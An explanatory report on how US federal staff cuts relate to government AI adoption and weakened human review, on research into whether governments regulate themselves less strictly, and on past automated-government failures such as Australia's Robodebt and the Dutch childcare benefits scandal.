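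ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't show how much the list influenced the cancellations. VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts and was reviewing all 76,000, so about 16 flagged contracts would have been cancelled by chance even if staff had ignored the list. The real overlap may be much larger than two dozen, though, because VA had not published a full list of cancellations. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked VA's inspector general to investigate.

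There is less evidence that AI chose which people to dismiss. In February 2025 OPM asked federal employees to list what they had done the previous week in about five bullet points. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three sources who said the replies would be fed into a language model to determine whose work was "mission-critical". Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses* reports that Elon Musk, who led DOGE, denied that a model would process the replies. OPM told agencies that answering was voluntary, and several told their staff not to reply. The sources described a plan, which does not show that anyone lost a job because of a model's assessment.

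DOGE did use a model on another set of staff emails, the replies to the resignation offer. beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers* quotes a WIRED report, based on internal materials, that DOGE staff at OPM classified these replies with Meta's Llama 2. This sorting is closer to clerical work than to choosing whom to dismiss.

Most people who left resigned or retired, so AI can't have selected the majority of them, but it may have affected who wanted to stay. Fortune (2025) covered a report that DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment among federal workers. A representative of an employment law firm told the magazine that agencies may always have been able to read their employees' emails, but she didn't think they were doing so. Language models make reading them easier. Employees who expect their emails to be read may be less willing to question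 an instruction in writing, which would weaken one of the checks that officials provide, even if no one is dismissed.

### Did the government mean AI to replace the people who left?

Some people in DOGE's circle said openly that AI should take over government jobs. Thomas Shedd, a technology official at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, suggested that "coding agents" could replace employees across the government, according to Tech Policy Press. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself. beSpacific's *DOGE Is in Its AI Era* quotes a WIRED report that an early DOGE recruiter was seeking engineers to put agents into federal offices and eliminate tens of thousands of positions. In March 2025, DOGE officials proposed relying more on AI to consolidate the VA department that handles benefits claims.

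These were proposals, and the tools agencies had in early 2025 could do much less. Fortune (2025) reported that DOGE gave GSA's own chatbot, GSAi, to about 1,500 workers while the cuts were under way. An internal memo suggested using it for tasks such as drafting emails. GSA had lost almost 37 per cent of its staff by January 2026, and a program that drafts emails could not have taken over their work. GSA said it had been developing the chatbot for 18 months, which means the project began under the Biden administration.

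The timing of the departures also suggests that AI did not replace people directly. About 65 per cent of the year's departures came in the second half, when people who had accepted the resignation offer reached their leaving dates. Those dates depended on the terms of the offer, not on whether software was ready to do the work.

The Energy Department comes closest to a documented case of AI replacing federal staff. Its inventory describes AI that works in place of a large coding and development team to speed up emergency reporting, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. The department may have dismissed such a team or avoided hiring one. Because the inventories leave out DOGE's own AI, other replacements may have gone unrecorded.

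Agencies are also recruiting again. In November 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told students that the government was "begging people to come", according to UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*. One new programme is to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists to bring AI into agencies. This recruiting suggests that AI had not already replaced most of the staff who left.

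### Did agencies turn to AI because staff had gone?

Officials themselves have tied the use of AI to cuts, as the health department's civil rights office did with its chatbot pilots. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, gave a shortage of staff and money as the reason for letting AI work without a person approving each step. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as calling the human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He said staff would have to let the tools do the work "and then report back to us".

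Growth in government AI began before the cuts, so they can't explain all of it. GAO found that use of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, grew ninefold at 11 agencies between 2023 and 2024. The White House was also pressing agencies to adopt AI regardless of staffing, and fully staffed agencies would probably have bought many of the same tools. The staff shortage better explains why officials now want to remove human approval from the process, since that is the part that takes staff time.

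Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told IT Brew that AI contracts could help agencies that have been short-staffed for years. She asked whether the employees who would use the tools had helped build them. If they had not, suppliers would have to guess how the work is done, and the employees most likely to notice mistakes may already have left.

### How staff cuts can lead to more delegation and less checking

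Suppose an office loses a quarter of its staff but has the same number of cases, so it gives part of the work to AI. The experienced staff best able to check the results are also clearing the backlog, so they spend less time on each check. Unnoticed mistakes make the software look more reliable than it is, which strengthens the argument for giving it more work and hiring fewer people. After some years, few employees have done the job by hand, and the office would struggle to take the work back.

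There is evidence for several of these steps, but nobody has measured the whole process in one agency. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, GAO counted 126 active AI uses in summer 2025, including models that prioritise which tax returns to audit. It also found that the IRS had lost 63 employees who worked on AI through staff cuts, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. The IRS also lost staff who knew the returns. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, calculates from OPM's data that 31 per cent of its tax examiners left in 2025. The IRS has started hiring examiners again, but 821 of the 822 new ones have temporary or fixed-term posts.

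However, losing AI specialists can also slow delegation to AI. GAO warned that the IRS would find it harder to build and deploy AI. An agency that can't build its own tools can still buy them, and buying a tool takes less expertise than finding out where it fails. Rojas said suppliers would have to "really up their game" in the AI they build into their products, which would make his department rely on them more.

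Rojas did say that an agent should have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and should run without a person only if the agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone between them and the outside. The agency would then monitor the networks and tools continuously. These measures can stop an agent from reaching files it shouldn't see, but they don't show whether it rejected a farmer's valid application using only files it was allowed to open. An agency needs someone who knows the programme's rules to find that mistake.

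Others at the event disagreed with him about people's role. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep humans in the loop because of the threat AI poses to security. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, saying that the person who hands it over remains responsible.

### How many reviewers would 500,000 cases need?

The Transportation Department has considered a similar step for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking and bus companies. Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for that agency and several others in the department, told a technology conference in Virginia that the agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year, according to FedScoop. There are around 7 million drivers, and the agency believes that many fraudulent companies escape its checks. Saini said that for the most ambitious uses of AI there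 is no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", or else "your human will always be your limiting factor". Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official in another part of the department, told a different event that many people regard humans as a "choke point". He predicted that humans would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", according to ProPublica.

Reviewers' time would limit how many cases could be reviewed. If one person can spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews, after leave, training and other duties, the number of reviewers needed is the number of cases times the minutes per case, divided by 60 and then by 1,500.

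| Minutes per case | Hours a year for 500,000 cases | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,667 | 11 |
| 5 | 41,667 | 28 |
| 15 | 125,000 | 83 |
| 30 | 250,000 | 167 |
| 60 | 500,000 | 333 |

A reviewer can check in two minutes that a file is complete, but that is hardly enough time to disagree with it. At 15 minutes per case, the agency would need 83 people to review every case, about 2 per cent of the number the department had lost by January 2026. At the present volume, the department could therefore have every case reviewed if it chose to pay for the staff.

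Saini's argument is stronger if AI lets the agency handle many more cases. Reviewing ten times as many inspections at 15 minutes each would take 833 people. Approving every action is also more work than reviewing every case. If an agent took six actions per inspection and a person spent five minutes approving each action, the original 500,000 inspections would take 167 people.

He suggested that an agent could start by asking a company for documents, and that the department could hand over "benign decisions" while still meeting the government's duty to explain what it does. He did not propose removing people from every decision. Separating benign decisions from the rest makes sense because a wrong finding that a company is unsafe could close it, while an unnecessary request for documents would take up an afternoon.

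The department could leave the low-risk steps to software and have people check a random sample. Checking 25,000 cases, or one in 20, for half an hour each would take about eight reviewers. If 2 per cent of cases were wrong, the error rate estimated from the sample would normally be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. Sampling would not stop an individual mistake before it took effect, so companies would still need a quick way to reach a person and appeal.

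### Officials who expect people to stay

Other officials say AI will not replace people. "We are never going to replace humans," said Tiffany Swygert, a technology official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programmes. She said the agency's work was too complex. At the conference where Saini spoke, Melody Bell of the Energy Department promised never to "take the human being out of the equation". Officials at the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement have also hesitated to use AI agents.

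These statements don't necessarily conflict with Saini's. Swygert was talking about jobs and Saini about approvals, and an agency could keep its whole workforce while letting software act without approval. It could also formally require a person's approval but give each reviewer 3,000 cases a week. To judge either promise, the public would need to know how many people review the software's work and how long they have for each case.

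CMS has a good reason to use AI that is unrelated to the cuts. It receives 4 to 5 million claims for payment a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators, who would have about three seconds for each claim if they spent an eight-hour day checking them all. CMS therefore runs about 250 models daily to find suspicious billing, and investigators, lawyers and inspector general staff spend hours together on the cases with the highest risk. FedTech reports that the agency got back $14 for every dollar it spent on fraud prevention in the 2024 financial year, but gives no figure for honest claims that the models flagged by mistake.

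VA's internal chatbot has more than 95,000 users, who say it saves them two to three hours a week. If they are right, the total equals the working time of about 4,750 to 7,100 full-time employees. VA's workforce shrank by almost 35,000 in the period GAO measured, so even by the users' estimate, the time saved would equal at most about a fifth of the lost hours, and time saved on office work can't replace nursing hours.

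### Faster claims for veterans, and the dispute over accuracy

The best-known gain is in VA disability claims. FedTech reports that the agency's Automated Decision Support system helped cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81, and the backlog fell below 100,000 for the first time since 2020. Those two months matter a great deal to veterans who may need the money for rent or treatment. A quicker decision also lets them appeal sooner if it is wrong.

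Critics question whether the quicker decisions are accurate. VA reported 94 per cent accuracy per issue but only 83 per cent per claim. Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told a House hearing in April 2026 that "quality must be treated more substantially than speed".

The two figures can both be correct, because the higher one measures single decisions and the lower one measures whole claims. A claim often covers several conditions, such as a bad knee and hearing loss, and presumably counts as accurate only if VA decided every one correctly. If a claim covered three conditions, each with an independent 94 per cent chance of being decided correctly, the whole claim would be right 83 per cent of the time. The lower figure matters more to veterans, since it means that about one claim in six contains a mistake.

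Neither figure shows whether AI made decisions better or worse. That would require accuracy rates for claims decided before the system was introduced, or for similar claims VA decided without it. The 60-day improvement does not show how much AI contributed either, since FedTech says only that the system helped, and other changes at VA may also have helped. VA could answer much of this by publishing error rates for claims with and without automated support, grouped by the number and type of issues.

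VA is losing the people who could find those errors. By Haddad's count, about 2,600 claims examiners have left since January 2025, and VA has hired only 19. In a typical year it hires around a thousand between January and August. Examiners learn to recognise wrong decisions by making many decisions themselves, so VA will have few newly trained people to check the system even if the current examiners do it well.

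## Do governments police themselves less strictly than they police others?

American agencies check their own AI, as the Department of Veterans Affairs does with its claims software, and their reports leave many entries about safeguards blank. The agencies' dual role as users and monitors could explain the blanks, but so could a shortage of staff or unclear rules. Nobody has yet separated these explanations in the case of AI. Research on pollution, drinking water and offshore drilling comes closer to doing so, because governments have regulated their own activities in those areas for decades and kept records.

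The political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal raised the problem in 1977 in *Can the government regulate itself?* They pointed out that even efficient and responsive agencies may fail when a public goal requires one agency to change the behaviour of another. They concluded that large public enterprises and widespread public regulation might be incompatible.

### How a dual role could weaken oversight

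Officials usually get more credit for promoting a technology than for policing it. An official who launches a chatbot can show the minister a working product, which is harder for one who prevented a bad launch. Legislators may also be more willing to fund a new service than a review of an old one. If these rewards affect how officials behave, we would expect agencies with both tasks to be worse at policing than at promoting, and to be least careful when a launch date is close.

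An agency that runs an AI system also holds the evidence about it. It chooses what to test and may avoid tests that could lead to expensive repairs. If it does, its published record would show fewer problems than outsiders find when they gain access, and the gaps would be most common where problems are most expensive to fix.

Officials may also hesitate to punish a sister agency. A fine on a public hospital takes money away from treating the patients the regulator wants to protect, and no regulator can shut down the navy for polluting a harbour. An agency can also appeal to its political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost several court and administrative battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, and then Congress granted it an exemption. If regulators do hold back, public bodies are likely to break rules more often than similar companies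 and receive lighter penalties.

Finally, the promoter and the overseer often answer to the same person. A minister who wants a programme to go ahead can order the overseer to be quick, or appoint one who already agrees. Enforcement would then change after elections even if the risks stayed the same. Putting the two jobs in separate offices would not prevent this if one minister controlled both.

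A government that lacks money, specialists or clear instructions can look as if it is going easy on itself. If these weaknesses were the whole explanation, regulators with a single task would do just as badly on the same budget.

### Public and private facilities under the same law

The best data on whether regulators go easy on public bodies come from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015), which compared American power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Governments own some of these facilities and companies own others, but both kinds do similar work under the same rules, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforce.

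Their theory is that a facility obeys a rule when obeying costs less than breaking it. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. The public manager also has less to fear from a violation, because no competitor will take the facility's customers and a penalty is less likely.

For clean air rules, Konisky and Teodoro used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 per cent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 per cent of them government-owned. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89 per cent of them government-owned. The comparison allowed for past violations, the type of facility, its state, the year and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment.

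| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water violations that affect health | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | About 29% more | Yes |
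| Any penalty or warning for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is fairly consistent, but the differences are small. In a typical year, the share of public plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules was about one percentage point higher than the share of similar private ones. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other type of large air polluter in the comparison, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

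The evidence for lighter punishment is weaker, since only the difference in fines was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still treat the drinking water result as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every large utility rather than a sample. But chance also affects which violations lead to formal action, so having complete data doesn't settle the question.

The study can't show why public facilities do worse. Public managers may feel safe from punishment, or they may have less money for repairs. The comparison did not include facilities' budgets. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

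### Later evidence on water

Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), compiled a larger dataset of more than 2 million drinking water violations. Like Konisky and Teodoro, they found that public systems broke contamination and treatment rules more often. But they found that private systems broke testing and reporting rules more often, the opposite of Konisky and Teodoro's result. The results may differ because Konisky and Teodoro left out utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, and small systems break the rules more often.

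Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip cheap tests to avoid discovering expensive problems. From comments in the records, they found that many private systems had missed a required sample and never submitted it. Part of the private systems' better health record may therefore reflect missing tests. This supports the concern about control over information, but the problem isn't limited to governments, because anyone who tests their own product and pays for the repairs has a reason to test less.

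A blank in an agency's AI report could mean that no one tested the tool, just as a missing water sample could mean that a utility didn't test its water. If so, counting only known failures would make the least tested tools look safest. But regulators know how often a utility should sample its water and how much arsenic the water may contain, while OMB sets no comparable limit on errors for a tool that scores benefit claims.

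Regulators can also be lenient for reasons that have little to do with powerful colleagues. Environmental Health News' *Drinking water in Indian Country* reports a Texas A&M University analysis of water facilities that serve Native American tribes. From 2010 to 2015, these facilities received about 44 per cent fewer inspections under the federal water pollution law than others did. They were also 12 per cent less likely to face federal enforcement under the drinking water law, although they had more violations. Tribal governments probably have less influence in Washington than large cities do, so neglect seems a better explanation than deference. AI that affects people with little political weight, such as prisoners, could escape scrutiny in the same way.

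### Do these results apply to the state's own AI?

EPA does not run or promote city water utilities, so Konisky and Teodoro did not test a dual role. Their results suggest that a regulator may be lenient towards public bodies even if policing is its only task. Moving AI oversight out of the agencies that use AI would therefore not guarantee strict enforcement.

Most of the public facilities in the study were also local. The federal government owned only 64 of the 532 public power plants and hospitals, and 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities. A typical case involved a state official and a town, which answer to different voters. OMB and the agencies that report their AI use to it answer to the president, so OMB may face stronger pressure to be lenient. The study can't confirm this. When Konisky and Teodoro separated federal, state, local and tribal facilities, the enforcement results were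 mixed, probably because some groups were small.

AI rules also leave agencies more discretion than pollution rules do. A US agency decides whether its own AI is high-impact, but a public power plant can't exempt itself from an emission limit. To repeat the comparison for AI, researchers would need a law that set the same duties for public and private users, such as a benefits office and an insurer that both score claims for fraud. OMB's safeguards don't allow this comparison because they bind only federal agencies.

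### Agencies with two jobs

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, tested agencies with several missions more directly. Between 2002 and 2008, OMB rated 1,062 federal programmes, partly on how well they met their goals. Carrigan combined those goal ratings into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies.

The 38 agencies that both regulated and did other work scored 47.9 on average, compared with 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did no regulation. Agencies with mixed tasks still scored about nine points lower than the others after Carrigan controlled for their funding and political leaning, and also when he compared agencies within the same department.

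This supports the suspicion of mixed missions but not the usual explanation, that other work crowds out policing. If it did, the regulatory programmes of these 38 agencies should have scored lower than their other programmes, but they averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. Carrigan also considers whether staff with several missions are less sure what their agency wants from them. In a government survey, 29 per cent of employees at the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent at other agencies. This gap is too small to be the whole explanation.

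The scores have other weaknesses. The mixed agencies may have harder jobs. An agency could earn a good score by setting itself easy goals, so the ratings might not reveal that a regulator had stopped asking much of an industry. OMB, which answers to the president, gave much higher scores to conservative agencies during a Republican administration. An ideological difference as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to a gap of about 11 points, more than the gap between mixed and other agencies. Carrigan treats this as a bias in the ratings.

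Carrigan's findings suggest that a chief AI officer with two jobs would do both less well. Agencies might then adopt AI clumsily as well as check it poorly, which would also harm the administration's own aims. But one officer's duties are much narrower than an agency's missions, so the findings may not apply, and some agencies with mixed missions in Carrigan's data did well.

### The offshore drilling regulator

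In 1982 the US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service, which leased the federal seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed safety. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of the companies they regulated, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months.

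Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and began to break it up a month after the explosion. By October 2011 the department had an office that collected revenue, a bureau that managed leases and another that enforced safety rules.

Leasing and safety were separate for less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that combined them in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites duplicated management and computer systems as reasons, and says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies, not the old agency's structure. But E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that reviews at the department and by a presidential commission had called for "fundamental" reforms, including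 separate oversight. These findings are compatible, since a company can cause an accident that a stricter regulator might have prevented.

It is hard to tell how much the split itself improved safety, because the Interior Department also introduced stricter standards for the equipment that prevents blowouts, made companies run safety management systems and expanded its capacity for inspections. The department says all these rules remain in force after the merger. The rules could have made drilling safer without a separate bureau, although a bureau with no leases to sell may have found it easier to write and enforce them.

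The department rejoined leasing and safety but left revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest, which shows that the conflict it still takes seriously is the one involving revenue. Yet revenue staff had worked mainly from Colorado, while most of the offshore staff worked in the Gulf region, so revenue staff were probably not the main day-to-day influence on the inspectors.

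Politicians outside the agency may have had more influence. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post by a political scientist, argues that the service sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. Carrigan also found that political and public preferences could shape the priorities of agencies with several missions. Members of Congress who wanted quick permits could have pressured even a bureau that dealt only with safety.

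The main lesson for AI is that a department head can undo a separation made within the department. The secretary controlled both leasing and safety throughout, and one secretary's order reversed an earlier secretary's order. A department that moved its AI reviewers away from its AI developers could also reverse that move. The comparison is weaker on accidents, because everyone could see the oil, while an AI system's mistakes can stay hidden.

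### Nuclear power, aviation and banking

Congress has separated promotion from policing in several ways. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed nuclear power and licensed reactors. It gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development work to another agency. The new regulator had its own leadership and budget, but it still depended on Congress and on the existing pool of nuclear specialists.

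In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the statutory mission of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation safety, but left the agency's structure in place. The agency still depended on the expertise of manufacturers' employees for much of its certification work, including on Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Similarly, a chief AI officer who relies on suppliers' test results would probably still depend on them after being ordered to stop promoting AI.

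After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress compromised over whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should both set interest rates and supervise banks. Critics feared that it would set rates to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Defenders replied that close contact with banks gave it information it needed to manage the economy. As Carrigan recounts, Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve under a new vice chairman, and moved consumer protection to a bureau with its own head that formally remained part of the central bank.

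### What separation can cost

Carrigan argues that keeping two tasks in one agency can sometimes be better than splitting them, because tasks with conflicting goals may still depend on the same information. For example, deciding whether to lease a stretch of seabed and inspecting a well there both require knowledge of the rock, the depth and the company. The offshore industry's trade association made a related complaint that the separate bureaus could lead to inconsistencies and delays.

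AI oversight depends even more on inside knowledge. The staff who run a benefits tool know which files it handles badly, what they have learned to ignore and when the supplier last changed the model. An outside reviewer may see only the final scores. Separating reviewers from the agency could therefore make them freer to criticise but less able to find faults, unless they can examine the tool and question the people who use it.

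A separate regulator can also be captured by the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, list this among the risks of independence, along with less transparency and less accountability to elected politicians. An independent AI reviewer that hired from the companies selling AI to government could escape the agencies' influence but come to share the suppliers' view. Accountability is also a fair concern, because voters can remove a president who tolerates bad software more easily than they can remove an expert board that blocks good software.

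Politicians can also weaken a separate regulator by cutting its funding. Many scholars consider an agency's own income, such as fees from the companies it regulates, more important for independence than protecting its leaders from dismissal. But some fear that fees leave a regulator too close to the companies that pay them, and Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way. The offshore bureaus had no such security. According to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, the administration proposed cutting their combined staff by 20 per cent, while a House bill would cut spending on the leasing bureau by 20 per cent and on the safety bureau by 11 per cent.

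A separate budget at least makes such cuts visible. Under the merger order, the new director reviews how many staff work on inspection, enforcement, leasing and permits, so the bureau could weaken inspection by moving staff to other work, even if Congress cut nothing. In an agency's AI office, the same people may write tools one month and test them the next, and a published budget wouldn't show how much time they spent on testing.

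Legal independence is also a poor guide to how an overseer behaves. Carrigan and Poole describe how economists judged the independence of central banks by examining both the laws that protected a bank and whether it financed the government's debts, since a bank that kept lending to its government was hardly independent in practice. The equivalent for AI would be a record of how often an overseer stopped or changed a system that its superiors wanted, and what then happened to the overseer. US agencies could publish the record of interventions without changing their structure, although an overseer who never blocked anything might have been weak or might have received only good proposals.

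## Who discovered earlier failures of automated government?

Governments rarely publish how often an overseer stopped an automated system. But failures in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan became so large that investigators reconstructed who knew what and when. None of these systems used modern AI. Australia's software did simple arithmetic, Michigan's mainly matched records and applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office used an older kind of statistical model. OMB's definition of AI would probably exclude the Australian program. The cases are therefore a better guide to how institutions respond to bad automation than to the mistakes a language model would make.

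### How Robodebt created false debts

The Australian government used a programme popularly known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported at the time. If the assumed income was higher, the government could claim it had overpaid.

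Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, 26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income during that time. The software divides 26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and assumes she earned 1,000 in each. She now appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefit, and the government can demand some or all of the benefit back.

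Officials had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady, according to the official summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Robodebt used it on a much larger scale and left people to prove that the average was wrong. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than officials had assumed when they calculated the savings.

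The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some went without food, and some killed themselves after receiving demands.

### The warnings inside the government

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. In 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with that law. That year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed.

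In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief stating that the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March no longer mentioned averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The scheme began on 1 July 2015 without new legislation.

Staff handling the files noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Campbell also decided that a nearly complete critical report by the consultancy PwC should not be delivered to the department. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion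 on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid for the advice, but nobody finalised it or told the minister.

Internal checks had therefore found both the legal and arithmetical faults before the launch. The officials who were warned had promised the government savings they could not deliver without averaging, so they had a strong reason not to act.

### Why outside bodies took so long

Public complaints grew in December 2016. Early in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative. On 23 February Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 legal advice from him. His office asked again, and on 1 March the department sent the advice together with a newer opinion that contradicted it. The department also falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its process to meet the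 earlier concerns.

By then the Ombudsman's office had the most important document, but it did not use it well. Its April 2017 report left out a passage on legality that staff had drafted. The Royal Commission concluded that the inquiry "did more harm than good" because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) describes evidence to the Commission that Human Services officials "effectively co-wrote" the report.

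Two years later, in March 2019, the new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told the Ombudsman that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain". She asked him to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report, and he agreed. Before that report came out, government lawyers advised Leon that a woman suing over her debt had good prospects, but Leon did not correct what she had told him.

The tribunal that heard appeals against government decisions reached the right answer much earlier and with far less access. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt, using only one person's file and the statute. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year. The tribunal held these first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal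 would have brought the issue before a higher level, but the government did not appeal against the March ruling and kept collecting from everyone else. A later minister, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cited 424 tribunal cases involving averaging.

The government tried to avoid a public ruling by the Federal Court. People could sue over disputed debts, but the government could end the dispute by cancelling or recalculating the debt. Madeleine Masterton filed her case on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, filed in June with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service.

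These cases led the government to ask its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, for an opinion, which it received on 24 September. The minister responsible did not learn of it for another five weeks. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaging alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), the government conceded the main points of Amato's case six days later, and the court then made orders that both sides had agreed. The prospect of a judgment had been enough to make the government concede, though no judge had decided the question after a full argument.

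### What the investigators found after the scheme ended

Outsiders could establish more about who was responsible when they had greater access to evidence. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first class action settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, a temporary public inquiry that could compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

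Findings about individuals took nearly three more years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report in March 2026, more than a decade after the first events it covered. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use important admissions they had made.

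SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars, over three times what it had recovered from the false debts. On top of refunds, the government agreed to pay 112 million in 2021. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement worth 548.5 million, of which about 125,000 claimants will share 475 million. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, victims should receive the money before the end of 2026. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the class action's funder has since gone to the appeals court over its payout.

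The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on benefits. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted, and acknowledged that checks inside the state should have ended the scheme long before the court case.

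### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked their records later. It reclaimed the whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised many more.

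From 2013 the tax office also used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The human rights organisation Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were not told why an application had scored high, and that not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score. The model helped choose whom to investigate, but the repayment rule caused much of the financial damage, and investigators also targeted whole groups of parents without using the model.

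In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used one childcare agency. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, contested the decisions for years. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had advised managers five months earlier to compensate parents. They did not follow her advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020.

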